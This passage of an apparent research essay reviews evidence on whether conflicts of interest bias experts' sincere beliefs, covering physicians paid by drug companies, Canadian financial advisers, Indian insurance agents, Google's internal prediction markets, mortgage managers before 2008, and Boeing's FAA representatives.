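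To test whether promoted drugs work as well as the ones they replace, Carey and colleagues collected measures of each drug's average effectiveness from clinical research on statins, blood-pressure drugs and antipsychotics. After a payment, the average effectiveness of what physicians prescribed hardly changed, and the data rule out a decline of more than 0.007 standard deviations. But payments change only a small share of prescriptions, so even a substantial decline among those prescriptions would barely move the average. If 2 percent of a physician's prescriptions switched to a drug that was 0.3 standard deviations worse, the average would fall by only 0.006, which is too small for the study to detect. The study also can't show whether each patient got the right drug. It does rule out a large shift toward clearly inferior medicines, and it found no large improvement either.

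#### Cancer drugs and survival

The cancer study found no evidence that the payments helped patients live longer. After a payment, physicians treated patients who were healthier to begin with, which should have lowered the death rate even if the drugs did nothing. After accounting for this, Carey, Daly and Li could rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 percentage points in the one-year death rate.

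*Nothing for Something* also argues that a real benefit would have been easy to see. Most of the payments promoted immunotherapies, and the paper calculates from earlier research that the death rate should have fallen by 2.05 points. That figure assumes that a payment changed the treatment of every patient the physician had. If it changed the treatment of 6 in 100, roughly in line with the growth in patient numbers, the expected reduction would be 0.12 points. The study could not have detected a reduction that small, so its title goes a little too far.

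Their calculation of cost is more persuasive. Even if the payments saved as many lives as the adjusted estimate allows, the extra spending would come to about $140,000 per additional year of healthy life, more than the $100,000 that the researchers treat as the American limit for good value. Some benefits could still appear after the two years the study covered.

Some of the extra treatment appears to be poor. BMJ Group describes a study of cancer patients between 2014 and 2019, in which those whose physicians had received industry payments were more likely to get certain drugs that guidelines discourage or that cost more without working better. This association may partly reflect which physicians the companies chose to pay.

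#### The case in favor of the lunches

The best evidence for the industry's side comes from statins. Grennan and colleagues calculated that without company-paid meals, use of the two promoted brands would fall by 19 percent and use of all statins by about 5 percent. Whether this would harm patients depends on whether physicians were already prescribing too few statins. If they were prescribing the right amount, banning the meals would make society better off by about 20 cents per heart patient.

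To estimate how far prescribing fell short, the researchers used results from a large British trial to calculate that a month of statins was worth about $516 to a suitable patient. Physicians and patients acted as though it were worth $368 less. The researchers estimate that meals help consumers whenever this gap is more than $225, even after counting what insurers spend on the drugs. In this case, then, the meals seem to have done more good than harm.

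The result depends on how well the trial represents American heart patients. Its participants had coronary disease, other arterial disease or diabetes, and people at lower risk have less to gain. Grennan and colleagues say their conclusion would hold even if only 61 percent of patients benefited as much as those in the trial and the rest did not benefit at all.

A bigger limitation is that the study compares the meals only with doing nothing. Around two-fifths of the extra brand-name prescriptions replaced generic statins, which cost patients about one-seventh as much. The health benefit came from the remaining patients, who would otherwise have taken no statin. Someone with no stake in Lipitor could have reminded physicians to prescribe those patients a cheaper generic. The study makes a good case that physicians needed a reminder, but not that it should have come from a drug company.

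### Gratitude, information and familiarity

The visits could influence prescribing because physicians learn something new, feel they owe the representative a favor, or think of the drug's name more easily when the next patient arrives.

Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt isolated the feeling of obligation in a laboratory experiment, *You Owe Me* (2017). Participants chose between two producers' products on behalf of another person. Sometimes one producer first gave them a small gift. Participants then favored the giver's product at the other person's expense, even though the gift gave no information about the product and they could expect no further rewards. They also reacted strongly against a producer who could have given a gift but chose not to. If physicians react the same way, a company that has always brought lunch may lose prescriptions by stopping.

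The participants responded to the gift even though they knew it was meant to influence them. A physician could likewise choose a drug out of gratitude without believing anything false about it. This differs from the role-assignment experiments, where people read the evidence in a biased way and reached a mistaken view of the facts.

The prescribing data fit gratitude or familiarity better than a simple purchase of prescriptions, in which larger payments should buy more of them. Carey and colleagues found nearly the same effect for payments under $20, and Grennan and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the effects of cheap and expensive meals.

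Why the effect fades is harder to explain by new information alone. A physician who learns that a drug works better than its rivals has no obvious reason to forget this within a year, whereas reminders and gratitude wear off. Carey and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which marketing was mainly informative for a drug's first 6 to 14 months and mainly persuasive after that. By 2011, Lipitor was the best-selling drug in history, so few cardiologists can have needed an introduction to it, though they may still have learned something about which patients to treat.

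### Whether physicians know

Prescribing data can show that payments influence physicians, but not whether the influence is unconscious, because a physician who sincerely comes to believe in a drug writes the same prescription as one who knowingly returns a favor. None of the studies of Open Payments asked physicians what they privately believed about the drugs.

Physicians' own accounts suggest that many do not see the influence on their prescribing. Michael Steinman and colleagues surveyed medical residents, physicians still in training, for *Of Principles and Pens* (2001). Sixty-one percent said that company promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought that other physicians were equally unaffected. The forensic experts who saw bias as a problem for their colleagues had a similar attitude.

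The survey does not prove that any particular resident was wrong. Grennan and colleagues' results suggest that many physicians would hardly respond to a free meal, but companies mostly avoid buying meals for those physicians. If a company regularly visits a cardiologist who feels immune to its influence, it probably expects the visits to affect what the cardiologist prescribes.

*Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions* (Fangwen Lu, 2014) reports an experiment in which testers visited hospital doctors in China and asked for prescriptions on behalf of a patient. Lu randomly varied whether the patient had insurance and whether the tester planned to buy the drugs at the hospital. Doctors could expect a share of the revenue from drugs bought there. When they expected a share, their prescriptions cost 43 percent more for insured patients than for uninsured patients, but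 insurance made little difference when they did not.

A fixed belief that expensive drugs are better can't explain what these doctors did, because they would then have prescribed them to insured patients wherever the patients bought their drugs. Some of the doctors may have been knowingly making money. Others may have found it easier to convince themselves that the patient needed the better drug when an insurer was paying. Newham and Valente found a similar pattern with subsidized patients, as the physicians who responded most to payments were those whose patients paid least. In both cases physicians seem to have held back when patients would have paid more of the cost themselves.

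#### Altruistic physicians

If influence depends on how much someone wants the reward, generous physicians should respond less to payments. Huang, Li and Basu tested this in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association. In their experiment, primary care physicians and cardiologists divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger in 25 rounds, and the price of giving changed from round to round. They classified physicians as altruistic if their choices clearly gave more weight to the stranger's gain than to their own. Of the 267 physicians in the analysis, 48 met this standard.

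Eighty-two percent of the less altruistic physicians received at least one payment from industry between 2014 and 2019, compared with 69 percent of the altruistic ones. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and specialty, Huang and colleagues estimate that the less altruistic physicians received $1,775 more a year. Some of this difference is probably due to selection, because altruistic physicians may turn down invitations or representatives may give up on them.

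A year after the first payment for a drug, the less altruistic physicians' annual spending on it was about $1,650 higher than it would otherwise have been, while the altruistic physicians' spending was about $3,430 lower. Huang and colleagues suggest that altruistic physicians may cut back to avoid seeming influenced by the payment.

The evidence that payments increased prescribing among less altruistic physicians is more convincing than the evidence that they decreased it among altruistic ones. Altruistic physicians' prescribing of the drugs was already rising before they received payments, and the decrease appeared only when the researchers limited the comparison to physicians who were all eventually paid for the drug. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that earlier trends would have continued, the effect on altruistic physicians was no longer statistically significant, but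 the increase among less altruistic physicians remained. With only 48 altruistic physicians, it is safer to conclude that they did not clearly respond than that lunches reduced their prescribing.

In the simple model of convenient belief, less altruistic physicians should have more biased beliefs because their stake is larger. But they would also be more willing to knowingly do a company a favor, so their stronger response to payments fits sincere bias and deliberate self-interest equally well.

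The gap between the two groups also depended on the type of drug. It was widest for diabetes drugs and blood thinners, where several products do nearly the same job, and very small for heart drugs, which include some with few good alternatives. When the options are nearly equivalent, a physician can pick the sponsor's product and still feel that the patient is getting good care, much as an adviser can when two investments look equally promising. Another explanation, from Huang and colleagues, is that visits about the more distinctive heart drugs gave physicians useful information, so even altruistic ones had good reason to prescribe more.

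## Financial advisers: costly advice sincerely believed

Unlike most physicians, who don't take the drugs they prescribe, financial advisers can put their own savings into the products they sell. If advisers recommended expensive funds only for the commission, we would expect them to keep their own money in cheaper investments.

### What Canadian advisers bought for themselves

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, used this idea to study two large Canadian firms that sell mutual funds. The firms' records from 1999 to 2013 cover more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients, and include most advisers' personal accounts. The advisers could recommend any company's funds and earned commissions on what they sold. Canadian law required them to treat clients fairly, but not to put clients' interests ahead of their own.

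The same kind of test has shown that real estate agents treat themselves better than their clients. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a study in which agents left their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more.

The Canadian advisers invested much as their clients did. These figures come from a 2018 draft of *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, and the figures in the published version differ slightly.

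| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of purchased funds by past-year return (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Share of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Purchases and sales per year, as a share of a retirement account | 31% | 39% |
| Purchases and sales per year, as a share of an ordinary account | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly fees of purchased funds | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Yearly return compared with the benchmark, after all fees and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

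Advisers and their clients almost entirely avoided passive funds, such as index funds, which follow a market cheaply instead of trying to beat it. Both groups also traded often and bought funds that had recently done well. Advisers did all of this slightly more than their clients.

The benchmark is the return on a mix of stock and bond indexes with similar risk. Before fees, clients trailed it by 0.7 percentage points a year, which could be due to chance. The funds' fees widened the gap to 3.1 points, and sales charges brought it to 3.2. Advisers did worse than clients before fees, but the commissions they earned on their own purchases made up the difference. The median client had C$23,500 invested, so a 3 percent shortfall cost about C$700 a year.

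Some of that money may pay for help with other things, such as taxes and retirement. Previtero and Xing (2025), in *Beyond Performance*, studied similar Canadian records and found that advisers' revenue depended mainly on how many investment plans their clients had, which the researchers used as a measure of planning services. Investment performance made no significant difference. Only about 9 percent of clients left each year, which suggests that they valued the service. However, clients who can't tell that their funds are too expensive may not be able to tell whether the planning is worth the price either, and Previtero and Xing do not answer that question.

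Clients and advisers could also have invested alike because people who prefer expensive funds choose like-minded advisers. To check this, Linnainmaa and colleagues looked at clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Most of those who stayed with the firm moved as a group to the same new adviser. Before the move, about 1 percent of a client's purchases coincided with the future adviser's, compared with more than 5 percent for the current adviser. Afterward, the overlap with the new adviser rose to nearly what it had been with the old adviser. This is good evidence that advisers influenced what their clients bought.

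Five financial institutions provided the researchers with data and Previtero's university with C$55,000 in research funding. The conclusion that advisers are sincere is convenient for the industry, but the researchers also reported the unfavorable finding that advisers' clients trail the benchmark by 3 percent a year.

### Why leaving the industry matters

The advisers' losses don't prove that they believed in the funds, because an adviser might buy an expensive fund just to be able to tell clients, "I own this one myself." The median adviser in the 2018 draft had about C$51,000 in a personal account and looked after C$2.5 million for clients. Trailing the benchmark by 3 percent would cost that adviser about C$1,500 a year, while ongoing commissions of 0.5 percent on the clients' money would bring in about C$12,700, before the firm took its share. Buying the fund would therefore pay for itself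 if it increased sales even modestly.

Advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves only to impress clients should switch to cheaper ones after leaving the industry. More than 400 advisers in the data stopped advising, and nearly 90 percent of them kept an account at their old firm. The funds they bought ranked at the 46th percentile for fees among funds of the same broad type, both before and after they left. These figures are based on new purchases, so old investments that people had forgotten to sell don't explain them. After leaving, the former advisers still had almost 99 percent of their money in actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market. They chased past returns a little less, but traded more.

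Other results also suggest that advisers believed their own advice. Advisers with a lot of their own money invested, relative to their clients' money, should be the least willing to invest for show, but they invested more like their clients than other advisers did. Advisers would also have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves had higher fees, more risk and better past returns than the funds that only their clients bought. Advisers had no reason to buy these funds for show, since no client was buying them.

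Together, these tests make it unlikely that most of the advisers were pretending. But the data cover only accounts at the adviser's own firm, so an adviser who kept most of their savings in index funds elsewhere would appear to believe in active management. The comparison of fees before and after leaving covers fewer than 200 people, some of whom may have taken advice from a former colleague.

### Where the beliefs came from

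The Canadian study shows that most advisers probably believed their own advice, but it does not show that commissions made them believe it. Everyone in the sample worked on commission, so the researchers could not compare them with similar advisers who did not.

Self-selection is one alternative to motivated reasoning, and it may be enough on its own to explain the advisers' beliefs. Someone who thinks that most savers should buy an index fund and leave it alone has little reason to become an adviser. A 2016 draft of the paper makes this argument.

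Commissions could still cause this selection. An adviser who recommends cheap funds earns less and may have to find other work, while one who believes in expensive funds can make a living. In a statement to Congress, the economist Antoinette Schoar raised the related concern that honest advisers may struggle to compete with those who attract poorly informed customers with exaggerated claims. Commissions would then make the average advice worse without changing any adviser's beliefs.

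Firms could also hire people who already believe in expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues consider this possible elsewhere but unlikely at the two Canadian firms, where advisers were more like franchisees than employees. The firms paid them no salary and checked little beyond their licenses.

Training is a less convincing explanation because advisers' habits changed little after they joined. On average, they chased returns and chose expensive funds about as much ten years into their careers as at the start. The 2018 draft also compares how between 135 and 211 former clients invested before and after they became advisers. Their habits changed little, but the draft's text and table disagree about the direction of the changes. According to the table, the yearly fees of the funds they bought rose from 2.39 to 2.52 percent when they began advising, while the text describes this as a decrease.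 If the table is right, the job may have had a small influence.

A bigger problem with this comparison is that these people were clients of firms whose advisers worked on commission before they became advisers themselves. They may have picked up their habits from advisers with a conflict of interest, so their earlier portfolios don't show what they would have believed in a market without commissions.

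### A result that disappeared from later drafts

In *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier version of the work, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) found trades that seemed to serve only the adviser. They studied funds with a back-end load, a penalty for selling early that shrank each year and usually disappeared after seven. Clients paid no fee up front when they bought these funds, but the fund company typically paid the adviser 5 percent of the investment immediately and 0.5 percent a year afterward.

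At that point, the adviser could earn more by moving the client to another fund. Another back-end fund would bring a new 5 percent payment. A front-end fund, which has no penalty for selling, usually paid the adviser 1 percent a year instead of 0.5, or C$100 instead of C$50 on a C$10,000 investment.

In most months, clients sold 1 to 2 percent of the funds they still held. Sales of back-end funds jumped at exactly seven years, but sales of front-end funds did not. Clients might have been waiting for the penalty to end, so the researchers checked what they did with the money. At the seven-year mark, 88 percent of sellers bought another fund, compared with 71 percent in other months, so most didn't need the cash. Of these buyers, 88 percent chose a fund of the same type, compared with 38 percent at other times, so most weren't selling to change their mix of investments.

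This is good evidence that advisers responded to their commissions, but the harm to clients was probably modest. Only 18 percent of the switches at seven years put the client into another fund with a penalty, so most clients could leave their new fund freely, though some would have owed tax on the sale. The researchers argue that clients pay for all commissions in the end, so a trade that benefits only the adviser must cost the client something.

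When an adviser and a client bought the same fund, the adviser chose a version with the same sales charges as the client's only 45 percent of the time. According to the researchers, this was because the client's version was often not the best deal for the adviser.

The seven-year test is missing from the 2016 and 2018 drafts, and the published abstract does not mention it. The original title was a question about "conflicts of interest or misguided beliefs", while the later title mentions only the beliefs. The omission does not mean the result was wrong, and the test still looks sound. The 2018 draft says conflicts of interest may matter a great deal for some advisers, but readers of the later versions would not learn that the researchers had found signs of this in their own data.

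The 2015 draft concluded that beliefs mattered more than conflicts of interest. Differences in advisers' pay explained 0.4 percent of the variation in how much their clients chased returns, and adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2 percent. Like the studies of audit fees, this comparison can't show what would happen without the payment.

### Undercover customers in Boston and India

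For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar trained people to pose as clients and visit financial advisers. The visits took place in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think twice about that financial advisor* (2012). Some clients presented portfolios that chased past returns, a habit that earns advisers money. Others presented portfolios that offered advisers less, such as low-fee index funds or a large holding of one company's stock.

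The advisers often encouraged mistakes that were profitable for them, such as chasing returns and buying actively managed funds with higher fees, even when clients already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Moving a client out of such a portfolio is hard to defend on the evidence, but an adviser who sincerely believed in active management would have recommended it too. The audit therefore can't show whether the advisers were acting out of greed or conviction. Linnainmaa and colleagues say their own results confirm the audit's findings, which they attribute to mistaken beliefs.

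The evidence of self-interest is stronger in India. In a series of field experiments, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, found that life insurance agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid high commissions. These products were strictly dominated, meaning that an available alternative was better for the customer whatever happened. Unlike an actively managed fund, which might beat the market, a dominated policy can't turn out to have been the better choice, so an agent who understood the alternatives would find it very hard to believe in the policy. Some agents may not have understood them.

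The agents also went along with uninformed customers' beliefs, even when those beliefs were wrong. This suggests they cared more about making the sale than about giving their own opinion.

From July 1, 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on equity-linked policies, whose value depends on the stock market, according to *Insurance Agents* (2025), from the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. A 2013 draft of the Indian study reports that agents responded by recommending other products that also paid high commissions but did not require disclosure.

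A fixed belief about which policy is best can't explain why the agents switched products. The rule didn't make equity-linked policies any worse for customers, so an agent who recommended them out of conviction had no obvious reason to stop. The agents may have expected customers to object to the commission once they saw it, but they could have switched to a product that was better for the customer. Instead they chose one that still paid well. They might have quickly convinced themselves that the new product was good, as people assigned a side often do.

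### After the bonus ends

If commissions can create beliefs, those beliefs might outlast the commissions. Chen and Gesche tested this experimentally in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*. They offered some advisers a bonus for recommending a lottery that suited only people who like risk. The client knew less about the options than the adviser. The advisers then chose a lottery for themselves and advised a second client without a bonus. A control group was never offered a bonus.

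Advisers who had been offered the bonus chose the risky lottery for themselves, and recommended it to the second client, up to six times as often as the control group, though the typical difference was smaller. Because they had a control group, Chen and Gesche could show that an incentive changed what advisers chose for themselves, which the Canadian study could not show.

It is less clear that the incentive changed what advisers believed. In *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, Chen and Gesche attribute the behavior to advisers' desire to appear incorruptible. An adviser who stops recommending the risky lottery as soon as the bonus ends more or less admits that the bonus influenced the first recommendation. Continuing to recommend the lottery, and choosing it personally, avoids that admission.

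This weakens the inference from the Canadian advisers' own portfolios. A retired adviser who moved into index funds would have to face the possibility of having given clients bad advice for years, and could avoid that thought by continuing to buy the same expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues argued that this kind of discomfort should end when advisers stop seeing clients, but Chen and Gesche's results suggest that it might not. Still, a choice in a short experiment costs little, whereas the Canadian advisers kept paying high fees on their own savings. The longer they did so, the less likely it is that they were only protecting their image.

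On an LSE blog, Chen and Gesche argued that commissions might keep biasing advice even after regulators ban them. Their experiment supports this for advisers who have already given biased advice, but not for new advisers, who have no past recommendations to defend.

### Sincere and knowing bias in one market

An adviser can be sincere about one decision and self-interested about another. Nobody knows in advance whether a particular fund will beat the market, and some do every year, so an adviser can make a reasonable case for active management. As in *Bribing the Self*, a justification makes it easier to recommend the option that pays. It is much harder to justify moving a client into a similar fund in the month that a penalty expires, and an adviser can easily see that 1 percent is more than 0.5 percent. The Canadian advisers could have believed in expensive funds and still known exactly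 why they were switching a client after seven years.

Advisers to company retirement plans show a similar mixture. The 2015 draft describes a study by Dvorak, who compared the plans advisory firms designed for clients with the ones they offered their own employees. The two largely overlapped, as they would if the advisers believed in what they recommended, but the funds that appeared only in the clients' plans were more expensive.

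Advisers also differ from one another. The published correlations between advisers' own investment choices and their clients' range from 0.12 to 0.31, so a minority could have sold products they would never buy, even though advisers and clients invested similarly on average. The Canadian results also don't imply that the Indian agents were equally sincere, since those agents sold different products in a different market.

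The people who design a financial product may understand it better than the people who sell it. A fund company can set a high commission because it knows that commissions increase sales, while the advisers who respond to the commission think they are offering a good fund. The company doesn't need dishonest advisers, and may do better with sincere ones because they are more convincing. A rule against knowingly giving bad advice could catch an adviser who moves clients between investments only to earn a higher commission, but not one who sincerely recommends an expensive fund and owns it too.

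## Employees who judge their own employer's products and prospects

An employee depends on one employer for their whole salary and any promotion, while a financial adviser who loses a client usually has many others. Companies still rely on employees to judge whether projects will finish on time, accounts are right and products are safe. AI companies, for example, have their own staff test the models they build.

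*Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, cites a 2014 survey in which 28 percent of American private-sector workers, and 48 percent of those at publicly traded companies, received equity (shares or options) in their employer. An employee with shares loses money if the product fails, whereas an adviser keeps a commission even if the fund does badly. Equity therefore gives employees a reason to find out the truth about a product as well as a reason to hope it is good. The reason to find out the truth is weaker for someone who can sell before the bad news comes out.

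Employees often judge work that they or their colleagues did, so finding a fault can mean admitting a mistake or blaming a friend. This could bias even employees who own no shares, which makes it hard to tell how much of an employee's bias is financial.

### Betting on Google's own projects

From 2005 to 2007, Google ran an internal prediction market in which employees used play money to bet on the company's goals. Each security paid one unit if a particular event occurred, such as a product launching by the end of the quarter, so a price of 0.70 meant that traders collectively put the chance at about 70 percent. Each quarter, Google turned the play money into raffle tickets for $10,000 in prizes, or about $25 to $100 per active trader, so employees had a small incentive to be accurate.

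In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied these markets and similar ones at Ford and at a basic-materials company they call Firm X. They scored each security's optimism from +1, for the best outcome for the company, to −1, for the worst, and tested whether securities with higher scores paid out less than their prices implied.

An earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), gives the detailed results. Google's traders overpriced the best outcomes by about 10 percentage points and underpriced the worst by the same amount. Most of this bias came from markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, where the error was 24 points. By that estimate, a project that traders gave an even chance of finishing on time had about a one in four chance. The bias was smaller and not statistically significant in markets on product quality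 and on demand, such as the number of Gmail users. Traders were too pessimistic about outside events that would help Google.

Firm X's markets, which were almost all about outside events such as commodity prices, showed no general optimism. At Ford, employees overestimated how much focus groups would like new car features. But an optimistic bet at Ford always meant buying, so the researchers couldn't tell optimism from a preference for buying over selling. The 2013 draft lists an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, but the published paper's abstract mentions only Google.

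Google's employees were most optimistic about the outcomes they had most control over. This could be strategic, because Google displayed the market prices on its internal home page and a team could bet on its own project to reassure managers. The people working on a project and their friends tended to trade more optimistically, although only the result for friends is statistically significant.

Other evidence suggests that much of the optimism was sincere. After a 2 percent rise in Google's share price, traders priced optimistic outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, and the effect disappeared within about a day. A team trying to impress its managers has no obvious reason to bet more on its own project because the share price rose the day before. Recently hired employees were also more optimistic than others. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz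 suggest that they may not yet have learned that Google often set deadlines as goals rather than forecasts. They conclude that strategy, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all played a part.

The bias in prices was about 21 points at the start of the period and had disappeared by the end, but the employees themselves may not have become less biased. Prices also become more accurate when skeptics trade more and optimists stop trading. Traders with good past results tended to bet against the optimistic outcomes, and unsuccessful traders were more likely to drop out. The number of trades people had made hardly predicted how optimistically they traded.

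Cowgill was a Google employee until 2009, helped create the markets and later received financial support from the company. Zitzewitz had been a visiting scientist there. The finding that the markets made good forecasts suits both Google and Cowgill, though the finding about optimism is less flattering.

#### Does owning shares make employees more optimistic?

The share-price result shows that employees' beliefs changed with the company's fortunes, but not that owning shares caused this, since people may simply enjoy working for a company that is doing well. In their study of stock compensation, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that many effects of the daily share price on Google's employees were larger for those with more shares and options. They warn that Google may have given more equity to people who were already more sensitive to events around them. However, employees with more equity did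 not react more strongly to the stock market as a whole, and a personality measure of changeable moods was not meaningfully linked to the size of their grants.

On days when Google's share price rose, employees were more optimistic about the company's performance but reviewed new ideas and job applicants more harshly. An employee could therefore be too hopeful about the company and still be strict about a particular piece of work.

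#### When managers do not want the forecast

Even when employees give an honest forecast, managers may not want to hear it. Google's prediction market correctly forecast that the company would keep failing to hire a senior executive. The executive who admitted this at a company meeting joked about the lack of "brown-nosing" and said that Google had changed its plans. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at other companies in which senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project, one of which became a well-known failure.

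### Mortgage managers who bought houses

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later assumed the bankers knew house prices were about to collapse. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this assumption by looking at the bankers' own homes, much as other researchers looked at the funds Canadian advisers bought for themselves.

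A house is a large part of most families' wealth, so someone who expects prices to crash has a strong reason to put off buying one. Buying a house also doesn't affect a banker's bonus. Home purchases are therefore a better test of belief than shares in one's own employer, which people may hold out of loyalty. Because people also need somewhere to live, the researchers concentrated on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes, which are easier to postpone than a first purchase.

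Researchers used public records to trace the property deals of 400 mid-level managers on the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. For comparison, they also traced the deals of 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate.

The mortgage managers did not sell their homes early. In 2005, near the peak, they bought 12 second homes or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts is statistically significant after adjusting for age and for owning several homes, but the difference from the lawyers is not. The gap between managers and analysts was largest in Southern California, where the bubble was much bigger than in New York, although that comparison covers only 52 people.

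The researchers also compared each person's returns on property with what they would have earned if they had not bought or sold any homes after 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had lowered the mortgage managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'.

If the mortgage managers had known that their bonuses would soon disappear, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Instead, the average price went from 3.2 times income before the boom to 3.4 times during it. Rising income alone therefore does not explain their purchases, although average income among the managers who bought homes did rise by 37 percent from the early 2000s to the boom, compared with 16 percent among the analysts. Many of the managers also sold these homes in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs.

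This is good evidence against the idea that most of these managers foresaw the crash. It is weaker evidence that their jobs biased them, because the analysts and lawyers didn't foresee it either. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that even a careful reading of the available information might not have revealed the bubble. People who were already enthusiastic about housing may also have chosen to work in mortgage finance.

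A comparison within the industry comes closer to testing the effect of the job. On the same measure, the 161 managers who worked for firms that issued the securities did 6 percentage points worse with their own homes than the 239 who worked for investors. We would expect this if selling mortgage securities made people more confident about housing, but the managers were not randomly assigned to issuers or investors.

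The managers could have believed in the housing market and still known that they were selling bad loans. In emails that later came out in lawsuits, people who put together mortgage securities called them garbage. The managers were probably not high-risk borrowers themselves, so their homes are evidence of what they thought about house prices in general, not about the riskiest loans. The researchers also couldn't see whether any of them had bet against housing in other ways, such as by short-selling homebuilders' shares.

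### Stock options and whistleblowing

An employee who has noticed false accounts may keep quiet to protect the value of their equity. Options make this incentive especially strong. Suppose an employee has options to buy 1,000 shares at $20 each, and the shares trade at $30. The employee could make $10,000 by exercising the options now. If a scandal cuts the price to $18, exercising them would make nothing, while ordinary shares worth $10,000 at $30 would still be worth $6,000.

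*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more options while misreporting their finances than they did in other years, and more than other companies did. The companies that granted the most were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. According to CFO, misreporting companies that avoided a whistleblower had granted options worth 2.44 percent of their shares, compared with 1.37 percent at those that had one. Fortune (2017) reports that grants fell by 32 percent after the misreporting ended.

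Call and colleagues suggest that managers were using the options to discourage whistleblowing. The fall in grants afterward fits this, but a simpler explanation may be that fast-growing companies grant many options while their shares are rising and cut back when the price collapses. Posner (2016) notes that the study used 784 class-action lawsuits by shareholders, and investors often sue after a collapse. If some of those suits were unfounded, the employees at those companies had nothing to report. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects.

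In theory, equity could also encourage whistleblowing. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents the argument that people who own part of a company benefit in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it grows. That long-run benefit should matter more to employees who can't sell for years than to those who plan to sell soon.

If options do reduce whistleblowing, they could do so in two ways. Some employees may know that the accounts are false but keep quiet because of their options. Others may look at the same accounts and, influenced by their options, sincerely judge them aggressive but acceptable. Neither group reports anything, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting whistleblowers. They could instead measure private judgments, for example by paying employees with and without options to predict whether an outside accountant would accept a disputed entry.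 Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers could lead the first group to report, but would not change the second group's belief that the accounts are acceptable.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees, known as authorized representatives, stayed on the company's payroll while they judged for the FAA whether parts of a design met the safety rules. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes the arrangement as nearly universal among manufacturers. It lets the FAA use engineers who know the aircraft well, but those engineers depend on the company whose work they are checking.

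Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated, and its majority staff published the findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and the investigators listed production pressure and "conflicted representation" among the main causes of the aircraft's failings.

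The investigators documented several cases in which authorized representatives did not pass on safety information to the FAA. According to Business Jet Traveler, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The representative had noticed a possible problem, so the failure was in not reporting it to the regulator rather than in an unconsciously biased view of the aircraft.

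Many representatives knew they were under pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, about four in ten respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and about three in ten worried about what would happen if they reported it.

A survey like this measures only the pressure that people notice. The other six in ten could include both people with sound judgment and people who had gradually come to share the company's view of the design. To tell them apart, researchers could ask representatives and independent engineers to assess the same design without knowing who made it, then repeat the exercise with designs labeled as Boeing's.

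Some of the errors may have been sincere. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers and a lack of openness by its managers. Engineers can believe a faulty assumption, and a tight schedule gives them a reason not to question it. But engineers with no stake also make bad assumptions, so the errors alone don't show that the schedule or Boeing's interests biased anyone.

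Working for the regulator did not guarantee independence either. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over who could serve as a representative and prohibited company supervisors from interfering with their work. An expert panel created under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate against representatives, for example through their pay. These changes mainly help representatives who see a problem and are afraid to report it.

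## Bans, rotation, firewalls and third-party payment as remedies

Regulators can try to remove the source of bias, for example by banning the payment, ending a long relationship or stopping the payer from choosing the expert. Governments have tried all three, but usually without a control group. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how factories got their pollution auditors.

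### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

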